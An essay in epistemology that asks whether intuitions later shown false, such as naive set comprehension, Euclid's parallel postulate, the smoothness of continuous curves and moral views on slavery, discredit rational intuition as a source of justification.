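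In that situation, the critic could not reasonably conclude that intuition is worthless, because her argument for this is self-defeating, but the rationalist could not reasonably conclude that it has any value either. Silva says that defenders of intuition must therefore directly address the evidence that it is unreliable. He acknowledges the irony of relying on intuitions to make this point.

Silva's argument seems right. A rationalist might reply that nobody could show that intuition is unreliable without using intuition to identify its mistakes. That may be true of some mistakes, but mathematicians can refute an intuition with a proof, and even if the proof rests on other intuitions, a rationalist has to accept the result.

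### Which empiricists are affected

The 1992 arguments are strongest against a strict follower of Quine who denies that intuitions are evidence and keeps all talk of meaning and justification out of science. Kornblith and Devitt can avoid them by treating intuitions as judgements informed by experience, but they must then show that experience informs our judgements about logic and colour. The arguments mostly do not apply to moderate empiricists. Bealer himself says it is unclear whether David Hume and the logical positivists belong among his opponents, because they seem to have given a special status to analytic truths and Hume's "relations of ideas".

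None of these arguments is a positive case for intuition. Casullo points out that showing one theory cannot account for some kind of knowledge does not show that its rival can. He advises rationalists to spend less time attacking empiricism and to look for empirical evidence that intuitions are reliable, which empiricists would have to take seriously. Pust replies in *Empirical Evidence for Rationalism?* that rationalists can defend intuition without such evidence, by appealing to intuitions about what justifies belief. He admits that this defence is circular, but thinks any defence of a basic source of justification must be. Under either proposal, rationalists still have to deal with the intuitions that have turned out to be false.

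## Intuitions that turned out to be false

Moderate rationalists expect some intuitions to be false, so a single mistake does not refute their view. How people discovered the mistake matters more. Sometimes an observation conflicted with the intuition. In other cases somebody proved the intuition false, and proofs also rely on intuitions, because a person has to see that the premises are true and that each step follows.

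### Every property determines a set

Bealer disbelieves the naive comprehension axiom but finds that it still seems true, and it is easy to see why. A property such as being red applies to some things and not to others. There would seem to be a collection of just the things it applies to, since a collection hardly needs anything more than its members. Russell's contradiction takes only a few lines:

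1. Every property determines a set containing exactly the things that have it.
2. Not being a member of itself is a property. The set of all cats has it, because the set of all cats is not a cat.
3. So there is a set, R, containing exactly the things that are not members of themselves. For anything x, x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x.
4. R is one of the things that x can stand for, so R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R.
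5. Suppose R ∈ R. By line 4, R ∉ R, which contradicts the supposition. So R ∉ R.
6. By line 4 again, if R ∉ R then R ∈ R. So R ∈ R.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so line 1 is false.

The derivation does not rely on observation. Apart from line 1, it uses only logic, including the principle that a contradiction cannot be true. The philosopher Graham Priest and a few others keep line 1 and accept the contradiction, but almost everyone else finds it easier to give up line 1.

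Frege's own assumption, Basic Law V, was slightly different. It states that two properties determine the same set exactly when the same things have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives a contradiction from it using a property P, which a thing has when it is the set determined by some property it lacks. Let p be the set that P determines. If p has P, then p is the set determined by some property H that p lacks. P and H then determine the same set, so by Law V the same things have them. Since p lacks H, it must also lack P. But if p lacks P, then p is the set determined by a property it lacks, namely P, and so it has P.

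Frege was less sure of Law V than of his other axioms. After Russell told him of the contradiction, he wrote that he had never hidden from himself "its lack of the self-evidence that belongs to the other axioms", as Dean Buckner quotes him in comments that Martin Davis posted in 2005 as *Frege on self-evidence, etc.* Even before Russell wrote to him, Frege had named Law V in the preface to his first volume as the one place where he could see a dispute breaking out. Still, he had held it to be purely logical, and Russell's letter left him "thunderstruck".

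Set theorists usually repair the axiom by requiring a set to start from, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* explains. Given a set S, any property determines the set of those *members of S* that have it. The members of S that are not members of themselves then form a set without contradiction. That set does not belong to S, because the contradiction would return if it did. Since the same reasoning works for any S, no set contains everything, which many people also find surprising.

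### Parallel lines in physical space

Euclid's parallel postulate, in its usual modern form, is that through a point not on a given straight line there is exactly one straight line that never meets the given one. Together with his other postulates, it implies that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry*, nobody before the nineteenth century thought that any geometry other than Euclid's described physical space correctly. Geometers did find the parallel postulate less obvious than Euclid's other postulates, and for about two thousand years they tried to derive it from them. Kant was more confident and, as the lecture slides *Kant and Geometry* explain, took Euclidean geometry to be a precondition of experiencing space.

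In the 1820s Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai separately worked out a geometry in which many lines through a point outside a given line never meet that line. Eugenio Beltrami showed in 1868 that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Attempts to derive the parallel postulate from Euclid's other assumptions therefore could not have succeeded, but the postulate might still have been true of physical space.

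The surface of a sphere is an example of a non-Euclidean geometry. The straightest path on a sphere is a great circle, such as the equator or a line of longitude. Suppose a woman walks from the North Pole down a line of longitude to the equator, turns through a right angle, walks a quarter of the way round the equator, turns through another right angle, and walks straight back to the pole. Her return path meets her outward path at a right angle, so her triangle has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. A sphere also has no parallel lines, because any two great circles meet.

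The angles of a triangle on a sphere add up to

180° × (1 + 4f)

where f is the fraction of the surface that the triangle covers. The walker's triangle covers an eighth of the Earth, which gives 270 degrees. A triangle that covers a millionth of the Earth has angles adding up to 180.00072 degrees, so a surveyor with ordinary instruments would find nothing wrong with Euclid.

A tunnel through the Earth would be shorter than the walker's paths, so someone could object that those paths are not really straight. But according to general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, matter curves space itself, so even the straightest possible lines do not obey Euclid's rules. The Earth's radius, for example, should be about 1.5 millimetres longer than Euclid's formulas would give from its surface area. The theory also predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend twice as much as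 a Newtonian calculation implied, because space is curved. Astronomers measured roughly this amount at the solar eclipse of 1919, and radio observations have since confirmed it very precisely. Cosmologists find that space is flat over the largest distances, as nearly as they can measure, but it is curved near any star or planet.

BonJour discusses non-Euclidean geometry and relativity in an appendix to *In Defense of Pure Reason*. Euclid's geometry had been the most striking example of a priori knowledge about the world, and its apparent failure did much to persuade philosophers that rationalism was untenable. A rationalist can reply that the geometry remains true of flat space. If a space is flat, the angles of every triangle in it must add up to 180 degrees, and no astronomical observation has counted against that.

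This is right about flat space, but the proposition Kant found evident was about the space around him. Nobody could have had the more cautious intuition about flat space before realising that space might not be flat. The cautious proposition may also be trivial. If "flat" only means "obeying Euclid's postulates", it is no more informative than "all vixens are female". The rationalist can avoid this by defining a small region of space as flat if an arrow carried round any loop in it, without ever being turned, comes back pointing in its original direction. If the walker carried an arrow round her triangle in this way, it would come back to the pole pointing 90 degrees from its original direction. With this definition, deriving the angle sum of triangles from flatness requires a non-trivial proof.

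Some philosophers would deny that the ancient Greeks ever had a priori justification for the postulate, because observation could take it away. Philip Kitcher thinks a person with a priori justification would be entitled to ignore information about the kind of world she lives in. Putnam thinks a priori truths would be ones it is always rational to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with the example of a person whose only senses are touch and a sonar like a bat's. She could believe on the basis of sonar alone that nothing is in front of her, then lose her justification by bumping into a wall, but her belief would not have rested on touch. Similarly, a belief could rest on reflection alone even if a telescope later showed it to be false. BonJour also says that an a priori justification only has to be "capable of warranting belief where experience is silent".

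### Curves without tangents

Early in the nineteenth century, mathematicians generally took it for granted that a continuous curve, one without breaks, has a tangent everywhere except at some isolated corners. André-Marie Ampère even published an attempted proof in 1806. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a family of continuous curves that have no tangent anywhere. One of them is

W(x) = cos(πx) + ½ cos(13πx) + ¼ cos(13²πx) + ⅛ cos(13³πx) + …

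Each term is a wave half as high as the one before and thirteen times as frequent. The heights shrink so fast that the sum never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the waves add up to a curve without breaks. But each wave is 6.5 times as steep as the one before, because it has half the height and only a thirteenth of the width.

A curve has a tangent at a point if the lines joining that point to nearby points on the curve settle towards a single slope as the nearby points get closer. For any point on Weierstrass's curve and any of its waves, say the one of height 1/2ᵐ, there is a place on each side of the point, no further away than 1.5/13ᵐ, where that wave and all the finer ones reach an extreme together. They are either all at their highest in both places or all at their lowest in both. These waves therefore tilt the lines joining the point to the two places in opposite directions, with a slope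 of at least 0.66 × 6.5ᵐ. The coarser waves can cancel at most about 0.58 × 6.5ᵐ of this. The remainder grows without limit for finer and finer waves, so the lines never settle towards a single slope.

Weierstrass had to refute the old belief by proof, because any drawing of the curve can include only a finite number of its waves. A drawing of the first three or four looks like a jagged line that might turn out to be smooth under a magnifying glass.

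The logician Solomon Feferman studied examples like this one, which mathematicians call monsters, to find out how far they undermine the everyday use of intuition in mathematics. Another of his examples is the space-filling curve, a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. Giuseppe Peano discovered the first one in 1890. In a message about his draft paper *Intuition vs Monsters*, Feferman (1998) confirms that he sees these older monsters only as counterexamples showing that certain theorems need all their assumptions.

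In 1904 Henri Lebesgue proved that a continuous curve that always rises from left to right has a tangent almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptions have a total length of zero. The same holds for a curve that rises and falls a finite number of times, as any curve drawn with a pen does. Weierstrass's curve rises and falls infinitely often within every interval, however short. The old intuition was therefore about right for the curves people had in mind, and it went wrong only when they extended it to every continuous curve. This is a good defence of intuition as a working guide, but the proposition that seemed true to Ampère was the general one, which is false.

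Feferman saw no obvious way to say the same about the Banach-Tarski theorem, the result that one solid ball can be taken apart and reassembled as two. His fellow logician Stephen Simpson (1998), in *Feferman's draft paper "Intuition vs Monsters"*, thought there was one. If we cut a solid into finitely many pieces that each have a definite volume, and reassemble them as another solid, the two solids have the same volume. Banach and Tarski's pieces are so scattered that they have no definite volume, and Simpson thought they show only that the rule about equal volumes needs the assumption that each piece has a definite volume.

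Simpson's theorem is correct, but Simpson suspects that Feferman objects to the comparison itself, because it treats solids as mere sets of points. Someone who is sure that cutting up a ball cannot double it is probably thinking of pieces that a knife could cut. If so, the theorem contradicts only a generalisation of her intuition to every set of points, which she may never have considered.

Simpson also wanted to keep an intuitive distinction between natural and pathological objects in mathematics, which he thought was useful for guiding research. Feferman asked in reply whether the system of real numbers is a natural object, whether curves are, and, if so, what exactly they are. These questions are hard to answer because Weierstrass's curve is made entirely of cosine waves, which seem as natural as anything in mathematics.

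Banach and Tarski needed the axiom of choice for their proof, but not all such surprises depend on it. Randall Dougherty and Matthew Foreman found a related construction that uses only open sets, which are regions without their boundaries. They fitted pieces of one ball into two balls of the same size so closely that no gap has room for even the tiniest bead, although the uncovered parts have volume. Feferman thought that proving this requires assumptions no stronger than those of ordinary arithmetic.

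### A whole and its part

Euclid also listed among his "common notions" that the whole is greater than the part. Applied to collections, this suggests that if you remove some members from a collection, fewer are left. The square numbers are only some of the whole numbers, and they get rarer as you count. Ten of the first hundred numbers are squares, but only a thousand of the first million. Yet every number has exactly one square, so we can pair them off:

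1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9, 4 with 16, and so on.

Each whole number can be paired with its square, with none left over on either side, so there seem to be just as many squares as numbers. Galileo described this pairing in 1638 and concluded that "more", "fewer" and "equal" do not apply to infinite collections. Leibniz took it to show that there is no such thing as an infinite number. In the 1870s Georg Cantor instead counted two collections as equal in size whenever their members can be paired off, and gave up the principle that a whole is greater than its part for infinite collections. He also proved that the whole numbers cannot be paired off with all the points on a line, so not all infinite collections are equal in size by his definition.

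The pairing itself does not refute the principle. It shows that we cannot accept all three of these claims:

- A whole always has more members than any part that leaves something out.
- Collections whose members can be paired off have equally many members.
- Some collections, such as the whole numbers, are infinite and have a size.

It can seem evident that a whole is larger than any of its proper parts, and also that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired one to one. For infinite collections, these principles conflict. Most mathematicians followed Cantor, who kept the second, because his theory proved very fruitful. But in 2003 Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso published a consistent theory of size that keeps the first and gives up the second.

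Bealer treats such conflicts as a confusion between two senses of "fewer", and holds that both intuitions are true. He may be right about people who now know both senses, but people before Galileo probably did not have two. A finite collection can never be paired off with a proper part of itself, so someone who thinks only of finite collections has no reason to separate the pairing test from the part-whole test. It seems to her, falsely, that her single idea of "more" works for every collection.

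### Every event has a cause

"Every effect has a cause" is analytic, because an effect is by definition something that a cause produces. "Every event has a cause" is not analytic, because an event is only a change in something, and that definition doesn't mention a cause. Kant nevertheless held that this second principle is necessary and that we know it independently of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may seem true because people cannot imagine having enough evidence to reject it. Even when nobody can find a cause, there might be one.

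Quantum mechanics gave physicists a reason to think that some events have no hidden cause that determines when they happen. If two radium atoms are in exactly the same state, one may decay within a minute and the other in ten thousand years. The theory gives the probability that an atom will decay within any period, and for radium this is one half over about 1,600 years. On the usual interpretation, nothing in the atom or its surroundings determines when it will decay. The theory's predictions have been so successful that many physicists accept this indeterminacy as a fact about nature.

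Other interpretations make the same predictions without giving up determinism. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles always have definite positions, which determine when each atom decays. Bohm has to accept that distant particles can affect each other instantly. In Hugh Everett's 1957 interpretation, now called many-worlds, the whole universe develops deterministically, and every possible decay time occurs in some branch of it. No experiment has yet decided between these views and the usual one.

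Even the usual interpretation does not clearly show that the decay has no cause. The instability of the atom's nucleus might cause the decay without fixing when it happens. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that a cause does not have to make its effect inevitable. The decay is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that every event has a cause that determines both that it happens and exactly when. Kant's principle is a weaker example of a false intuition than the naive comprehension axiom, because physicists might yet return to determinism.

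### Heaps

A cone-shaped stack of a thousand beans is a heap. It also seems that taking one bean away from a heap leaves a heap, because a single bean could hardly make the difference. But anyone who accepts both claims can apply the second a thousand times and infer that zero beans are a heap.

At least one of the intuitions behind the paradox of the heap must be false, whichever solution is correct. If the premises are true and the conclusion is false, then modus ponens is invalid, though it seems as evident as anything. If modus ponens is valid and the conclusion is false, then one of the premises is not true. The only remaining option is to accept that an empty table can have a heap of beans on it. The paradox therefore shows unusually clearly that intuition is fallible, even though philosophers have not agreed on which intuition to reject.

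Most philosophers who discuss the paradox of the heap reject the claim that removing one bean from a heap always leaves a heap. Williamson argued in 1994 that there is an exact number of beans at which a heap stops being one, although nobody can know what it is. Others think that truth comes in degrees. If each claim of the form "if this many beans make a heap, then one fewer does too" is 99.9 per cent true, a thousand such steps can lead from a completely true claim to a completely false one. Peter Unger instead argued in 1979 that there are no heaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa thinks that even if an argument led him to disbelieve one of the paradox's claims, that claim would still seem true to him.

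### A moral conviction

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, and that it is just for others to own them. Many people in the ancient world thought slavery was just, and some defenders of American slavery still appealed to Aristotle in the nineteenth century. Hardly anyone defends the view now.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was an intuition in the rationalists' sense. Aristotle argued for it, partly by claiming that natural slaves can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves. Observation can refute that claim about human abilities. He also reported that some of his contemporaries thought slavery was against nature and rested only on law and force, so understanding the proposition was evidently not enough to make it seem true. The people who found it obvious were also mostly free. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery,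 told an audience in 1852 that every man alive knows slavery is wrong *for him*.

A belief that people learn as children can come to seem true to them on reflection, without any argument. A slave-owner's son who had never heard of Aristotle's defence of natural slavery might still have found it evident that some people are born to serve. This conviction could have felt to him just like his conviction that it is wrong to break a promise. His upbringing helps explain his mistake, but it does not show that he had no intuition.

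People can also use one moral intuition to correct another, without observation. It may seem that punishing an innocent person is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a counterexample in which evil men will punish him and many other innocent people unless you punish him first. Anyone to whom punishing him then seems permissible has an intuition against the general principle. Others will keep the principle, and no proof can settle the disagreement as Russell's did for sets.

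### Mistakes of different kinds

| Belief | What corrected it |
|---|---|
| Every property determines a set | Proof from other intuitions |
| A continuous curve is smooth almost everywhere | Proof from other intuitions |
| A whole has more members than its part | Conflict with another intuition, then a choice of theory |
| Removing one bean leaves a heap | Conflict with other intuitions, with no agreed solution |
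| Euclid's parallel postulate holds in physical space | Observation, after mathematicians had developed alternatives |
| Every event has a cause | Observation, on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics |
| Some people are slaves by nature | Observation of people's abilities, and moral argument |

Before treating these cases as a reason to distrust intuition in general, we should ask whether they all have the same source. *Mistaken Intuitions* (2005), a post on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, lists a similar variety of errors, including the belief that a closed box with a duck inside weighs less while the duck is flying. Schwarz denies that a single faculty of intuition produces them all, and thinks we should judge each underlying process separately. The weight of the box and the geometry of spacetime could have been different, so physicists have to find out about them.

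A rationalist can use this to remove examples from the table. The belief about slavery was largely taught and was supported by false claims about people's abilities. Kant argued at length for the causal principle and did not claim that it is obvious as soon as we understand it. Hume had already written that he could conceive of something beginning to exist without a cause. The belief about curves may have been a generalisation from the curves mathematicians could picture.

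The other examples are harder to exclude. Bealer distinguishes rational intuitions from physical ones, such as the intuition about the falling house, by their appearance of necessity. Kant thought that the parallel postulate had to be true, so by that test his intuition was rational, even though the postulate concerns physical space. The naive comprehension axiom and the claim about heaps also pass the test. A rationalist who excludes these examples merely because they turned out to be false would make intuition infallible by definition, and nobody could then tell whether she was having an intuition until the claim had been proved or refuted.

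Schwarz explains errors in logic and set theory differently. He thinks that anyone who accepts Frege's Law V has failed to grasp what it means, since it could not have been true. Perhaps she has noticed only its harmless half, that if the same things have two properties, the properties determine the same set. The contradiction comes from the other half, that properties which determine the same set belong to the same things. This may be true of some readers, but Frege wrote the law and spent years deriving arithmetic from it. If he misunderstood it, a person can misunderstand a proposition without any sign of it, and her intuition about it will feel the same as one based on full understanding.

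## Whether past failures discredit intuition in general

Critics have used false intuitions about sets, space and curves to argue against intuition as a whole. The argument from fallibility is that because intuition sometimes errs, no intuition can justify a belief by itself. One false intuition would be enough for this argument, such as the one about sets that Russell's contradiction refuted. The track-record argument is that intuition has been wrong too often to be reliable, so this argument depends on how many intuitions have failed and how many have succeeded.

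### The argument from fallibility

Suppose a woman finds it obvious that nothing can be red and green all over. She knows that the naive comprehension axiom seemed obvious too, and having the intuition does not tell her that it isn't another mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that she should therefore not rely on it alone:

1. Intuitions are sometimes mistaken.
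2. If a source is sometimes mistaken, it justifies a belief only when the person also has a justified belief that the source is not misleading her on this occasion.
3. So no intuition justifies a belief by itself.

The problem is premise 2, because eyesight and memory are also sometimes mistaken. You might seem to see someone in a blue coat on a college lawn while an honest friend with good eyesight sees nobody there. People clearly remember locking doors that they left open. If premise 2 is true, seeing a tomato does not justify someone in believing that there is a tomato in front of her until she has a justified belief that her eyes are not misleading her. She could touch the tomato, but touch is fallible too. She could recall that her eyes have been reliable in the past, but then she needs a justified belief that her memory is not misleading her. Unless she reaches an infallible source,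 she will always need another justified belief, and nobody is justified in believing anything.

A general sceptic would welcome that result, but most critics of intuition would not, because they trust the natural sciences, which depend on scientists reading their instruments and remembering what they read.

Premise 2 resembles the sensible rule that a person should look for further evidence when she has a particular reason to suspect a mistake. Someone in a hall of distorting mirrors should not conclude from her reflection that she has put on weight. But she can trust her bathroom mirror without first proving that nobody has swapped it for a distorting one.

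Karl Popper criticised intuitionists for believing that whatever we intellectually "see" to be true must be true. Huemer replies in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his 2005 book *Ethical Intuitionism*, that few if any of them believed this, and that nobody has ever been able to tell him why a starting point has to be infallible. If he seems to see a glass of water on the table, he argues, he is justified in believing it is there, but he can change his mind if his hand then passes through it and a dozen other people say there is no glass.

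A better objection is that we know a lot about when our senses mislead us, such as in poor light, and much less about when intuition does. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that people can sometimes tell. For example, a person may notice that she has only a loose grasp of the concept of poignancy and give her intuitions about it less weight. This check would not have helped Frege, who understood his own axioms as well as anyone did.

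### The track-record argument

Someone who rejects the argument from fallibility can still distrust a source that is wrong often enough. If a friend gets half of all birthdays wrong, it would be silly to rely on his memory for them. The track-record argument applies the same reasoning to intuition:

1. Many propositions that seemed true on reflection alone have turned out to be false.
2. This is good evidence that intuition is unreliable.
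3. If a person has good evidence that a source is unreliable, and nothing to set against that evidence, the source does not justify her beliefs by itself.
4. So anyone who knows about the failures, and has nothing to set against them, is not justified in believing a proposition just because it seems true on reflection.

Most rationalists can accept premise 3. The victims of Cohen's demon don't count against it, because they have no evidence that a demon is deceiving them. The dispute is about premise 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critic has to show that intuitions are false at least as often as they are true. That standard is too demanding, since few people would rely on a source that was right 55 per cent of the time. But whatever standard the critic uses, she needs an error rate, which she can't get from a list of failures alone.

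Suppose there are 20 known failures. The error rate is 40 per cent if people have tested 50 intuitions, but 1 per cent if they have tested 2,000. The historical examples don't show which rate is closer to the truth. Historians of mathematics write about Weierstrass's curve because it surprised people, and they have no reason to write about all the times a mathematician found something obvious and then proved it.

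It is also unclear how to count the successes. It seems true that if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. A rationalist could change the names a million times, count each version as a success, and bring the error rate almost to zero. A critic would rightly object that these are all one intuition, but then she has to count failures the same way, and naive comprehension and Frege's Law V look very much like a single mistake.

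Critics can also point out that most unrefuted intuitions have never been tested. Suppose that 20 of 50 tested intuitions were false and that another 1,950 are untested. The overall error rate could be anything from 1 per cent, if all the untested ones are true, to 98.5 per cent, if they are all false. A rationalist cannot count the lack of a refutation as a success, especially for propositions that would be hard to refute even if false.

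On the other hand, the tested intuitions are probably not typical, because people tend to test what they already doubt. Geometers worked on the parallel postulate for two thousand years but rarely questioned whether things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. If 40 per cent of the tested intuitions were wrong, the error rate among the rest would probably be lower, though nobody could say by how much.

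A book of optical illusions may contain a hundred drawings that fool almost every reader, but no reader concludes that her eyesight is unreliable. She has also used it successfully to pick up cups and cross roads, so she knows roughly how rare illusions are. We have similar background knowledge about intuition in arithmetic and a few other subjects, but not in most of philosophy. Robert Cummins uses the lack of independent checks as a separate argument against intuition.

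### Which record an intuition belongs to

Even an accurate overall error rate could be badly misleading. Suppose that researchers have tested 1,000 intuitions, with these invented results:

| Subject | Tested | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite collections | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Finite arithmetic | 960 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The overall error rate of 2 per cent is twenty times too low for infinite collections and almost five times too high for finite arithmetic. A mathematician would be making a bad mistake if she trusted her intuition about an infinite set because intuition is right 98 per cent of the time, or if she became less sure that 7 + 5 = 12 because of what Russell discovered about sets.

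It is hard to judge an intuition by the record of its own class, because every intuition belongs to many classes. Gettier's readers, for example, have the intuition that Smith's true conclusion about the ten coins is not knowledge. This intuition is about knowledge, but it is also about an imaginary person and about coins. These classes may have different error rates, and nothing in the intuition itself settles which one matters. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

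Another disadvantage of narrow classes is that they are small. If philosophers had tested only three intuitions about knowledge and all three had proved correct, that would be weak evidence that such intuitions are reliable. A source that is wrong 30 per cent of the time would still pass three independent tests about a third of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.34.

Knowing why some intuitions failed helps show which others to doubt. People go wrong about infinite collections because they are used to finite ones. This explanation gives a reason to group intuitions about infinite collections together, even without hundreds of examples, but no reason to doubt intuitions about finite collections.

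### How much a poor record weakens an intuition

In *When are intuitions a good guide to reality?*, Climenhaga asks how much more likely a person is to have a certain intuition if its content is true than if it is false. This question is more useful than whether intuition is reliable, because the answer can differ from one intuition to the next and can show that an intuition is weak evidence without being worthless.

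Suppose that a proposition p is as likely to be true as false, and that propositions like it seem true to a certain woman in 90 per cent of the cases where they are true and 30 per cent of the cases where they are false. If p seems true to her, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(p, given the intuition) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

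If there are 200 such propositions, half of them true, then 90 of the 100 true ones seem true to her, and so do 30 of the 100 false ones. She therefore has 120 intuitions, of which 90, or three quarters, are correct.

Suppose she learns that false propositions of this kind seem true to her 60 per cent of the time, more often than she had thought. She would then have 150 intuitions, of which 90 are correct, so p has a probability of 0.6. Her intuition is weaker evidence than she thought, but it would stop being evidence only if false propositions seemed true to her as often as true ones did.

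Climenhaga has an example that comes close to this. The philosopher William Lane Craig argued that there could not be an infinite hotel, because a guest could leave it without reducing the number of guests. Critics replied that such a hotel seems impossible only because we are used to finite collections. If the critics are right, the hotel would seem impossible to most people even if it were possible. If, for example, it would seem impossible to 90 per cent of people if it were impossible and to 85 per cent if it were possible, the intuition would raise the probability that it is impossible from 0.5 to only about 0.51.

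The starting probability matters too. An intuition that would raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise one of 0.1 to only 0.25. A person can therefore have evidence for something she should still disbelieve.

A list of failed intuitions shows that false propositions sometimes seem true, but not how often. To find out, researchers would have to collect false propositions of a certain kind, including ones that never tempted anybody, and see what proportion seem true to people. In finite arithmetic the proportion must be tiny, since hardly anyone has ever felt that 2 + 2 = 5. Rationalists like Huemer think a person can rely on an intuition without knowing any of these figures. If she does know them, though, she cannot reasonably ignore them.

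### Correcting one conviction with a firmer one

Huemer replies that people discovered past failures of intuition by relying on other things that seemed true. Someone who measures the Müller-Lyer lines has to look at the ruler, and each line looks two inches long beside it. She believes the ruler because measuring seems to her more clearly accurate than judging by eye. In *Moral Knowledge*, Huemer holds that only other appearances can overrule an appearance, and that when appearances conflict we should keep whatever seems most obvious. The economist Bryan Caplan makes the same point in *Inescapable Intuition*, a 2013 blog post about Huemer, writing that people show a common-sense view to be wrong by finding that it conflicts with views "even more firmly grounded in common sense".

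Most people gave up naive comprehension after Russell derived a contradiction from it, because it was even more obvious to them that a contradiction cannot be true. If someone reacted by distrusting every intuition, including the one about contradictions, he would lose his reason for thinking that naive comprehension is false. He could then no longer count it, or any other intuition refuted by proof, as a failure.

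The history also gives some support to Huemer's advice to keep what seems most obvious. Frege was less sure of Law V than of his other axioms, and geometers were less sure of the parallel postulate than of Euclid's others. But people can easily misjudge how obvious something is. Williamson points out that philosophers have a strong interest in persuading themselves that the intuitions on their side are stronger than they are.

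Critics can answer that using intuition to expose its own errors does not vindicate it. If two clocks show different times, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement gives no reason to think that either is right. Correcting some mistaken intuitions is better than correcting none, but it does not show that the rest are all true.

This answer is correct. Huemer's reply rules out using the failures to reject every intuition, but it leaves open how many of the surviving intuitions are false. His reply also covers more than intuition, because he counts perceptions as appearances. Astronomers who measured starlight at an eclipse relied on how things appeared to them, but those appearances were mostly perceptions of photographic plates.

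Sharon Street made a similar argument about morality in 2006. If most of the moral judgements people started with were wrong, they have been testing bad judgements against other bad judgements, and centuries of this would not bring them closer to the truth. She compares it to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, replies with a story about a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two say the getaway car's number plate was X78 41A, and the other four give four different numbers. At least four witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be fairly confident that the two who agree are right, because two people would rarely come up with the same wrong number by chance. Similarly, if only a third of our moral intuitions were true, we might be able to pick them out, because only the true ones would fit together.

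The story shows that a mostly unreliable group of witnesses can still lead to a reliable conclusion. But there are millions of possible number plates, whereas a moral question often has only two possible answers, and two people guessing between them will agree half the time. The detective also made sure that the witnesses had not talked to each other, but people who grow up in the same society have been talking to each other all their lives, so the members of a slave-owning class could have had moral intuitions that fitted together very well.

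Huemer recognises that shared biases are a problem. He recommends distrusting intuitions that favour oneself or the practices of one's own society, and looking for agreement among the rest. He adds that psychologists and historians can supply evidence of bias, so it need not come from moral intuition. This is a good answer to Street as long as enough intuitions remain, but it means that agreement alone is not enough to justify trusting an intuition.

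### Whether there is one source to blame

Schwarz agrees in *Mistaken Intuitions* that if a single faculty had produced all the false intuitions on his list and comparatively few true ones, we should use it cautiously. But he traces the false intuitions to many different processes. People are bad at complicated probability judgements, for example, and are often very confident about them. They should distrust those judgements even if they are usually right about the weather and where their arms and legs are.

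One example from Schwarz's list is the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which has a prize behind it. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door with no prize and then offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first choice is wrong that often, and whenever it is wrong the prize is behind the door she can switch to. With two doors left, switching seems not to matter, and many people still find the correct answer hard to believe after seeing the proof, but their mistake gives nobody a reason to doubt modus ponens.

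Schwarz's reply is convincing, but critics can also use it against rationalists. If intuitions about probability and logic come from different processes, intuitions about arithmetic and free will may too, and then the excellent record of arithmetic would not support intuitions about free will. The known failures also cluster where philosophers most need intuition, in questions about infinity, causation, the structure of space and the boundaries of vague words, where everyday experience is little help. A rationalist who can defend only intuitions about small sums and people's heights has defended propositions that hardly anyone doubted.

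She can also reply that most of the failures are generalisations. Huemer says that the history of analytic philosophy "is littered with" generalisations that seemed true until somebody thought of a strange counterexample. One is that if X caused Y, then Y would not have happened without X. In his counterexample, two assassins shoot at an informer, and the first bullet to arrive kills him. That shot caused his death, but without it the other bullet would have killed him. Huemer thinks that people judge a generalisation by the typical cases that come to mind, and so miss the exceptions.

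Someone judging a particular case cannot make this mistake in the same way. The intuition that Lefty's shot caused the death might therefore be much more trustworthy than the generalisation it refutes, and the intuition about Smith more trustworthy than the old definition of knowledge.

However, when a judgement about a case conflicts with a generalisation, philosophers usually keep the judgement and count the generalisation as the failure. This practice gives intuitions about cases a good record whether or not they are reliable. Huemer himself thinks that intuitions about particular cases are more prone to bias from emotion and upbringing than very abstract ones. He favours formal principles that do not say what is good or bad, such as the principle that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. But these principles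 are also generalisations, and some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have offered counterexamples to this one.

### Doubt about intuition and doubt about judgement

Williamson thinks the critics are attacking much more than they realise. In *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement*, he argues that philosophers call an ordinary judgement an intuition when they have a sceptical doubt about it in mind. A passage from his 2007 book, reproduced in the blog post *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011), describes "That's only an intuition" as "ill-posed in the same way" as "That's only a judgment". Some judgements are bad, but the mere fact that something is a judgement is no reason to doubt it. A critic who counts all the mistakes people have made without explicit reasoning will have to include the kind of judgement a physicist makes when she decides that a reading is so strange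 that the instrument must be faulty.

Williamson accepts that we need some reason to think that beliefs tend to be true, but he thinks that evolutionary explanations assume what they should explain. He also rejects Donald Davidson's principle that we should interpret people so as to make most of their beliefs true. He suggests instead that what a person's thoughts are about depends on what would give her the most knowledge. Suppose a child has watched her neighbour for years but has mostly wrong ideas about him, and a stranger in another town happens to fit those ideas better. Her thoughts are still about the neighbour, because he is the one she is in a position to know about.

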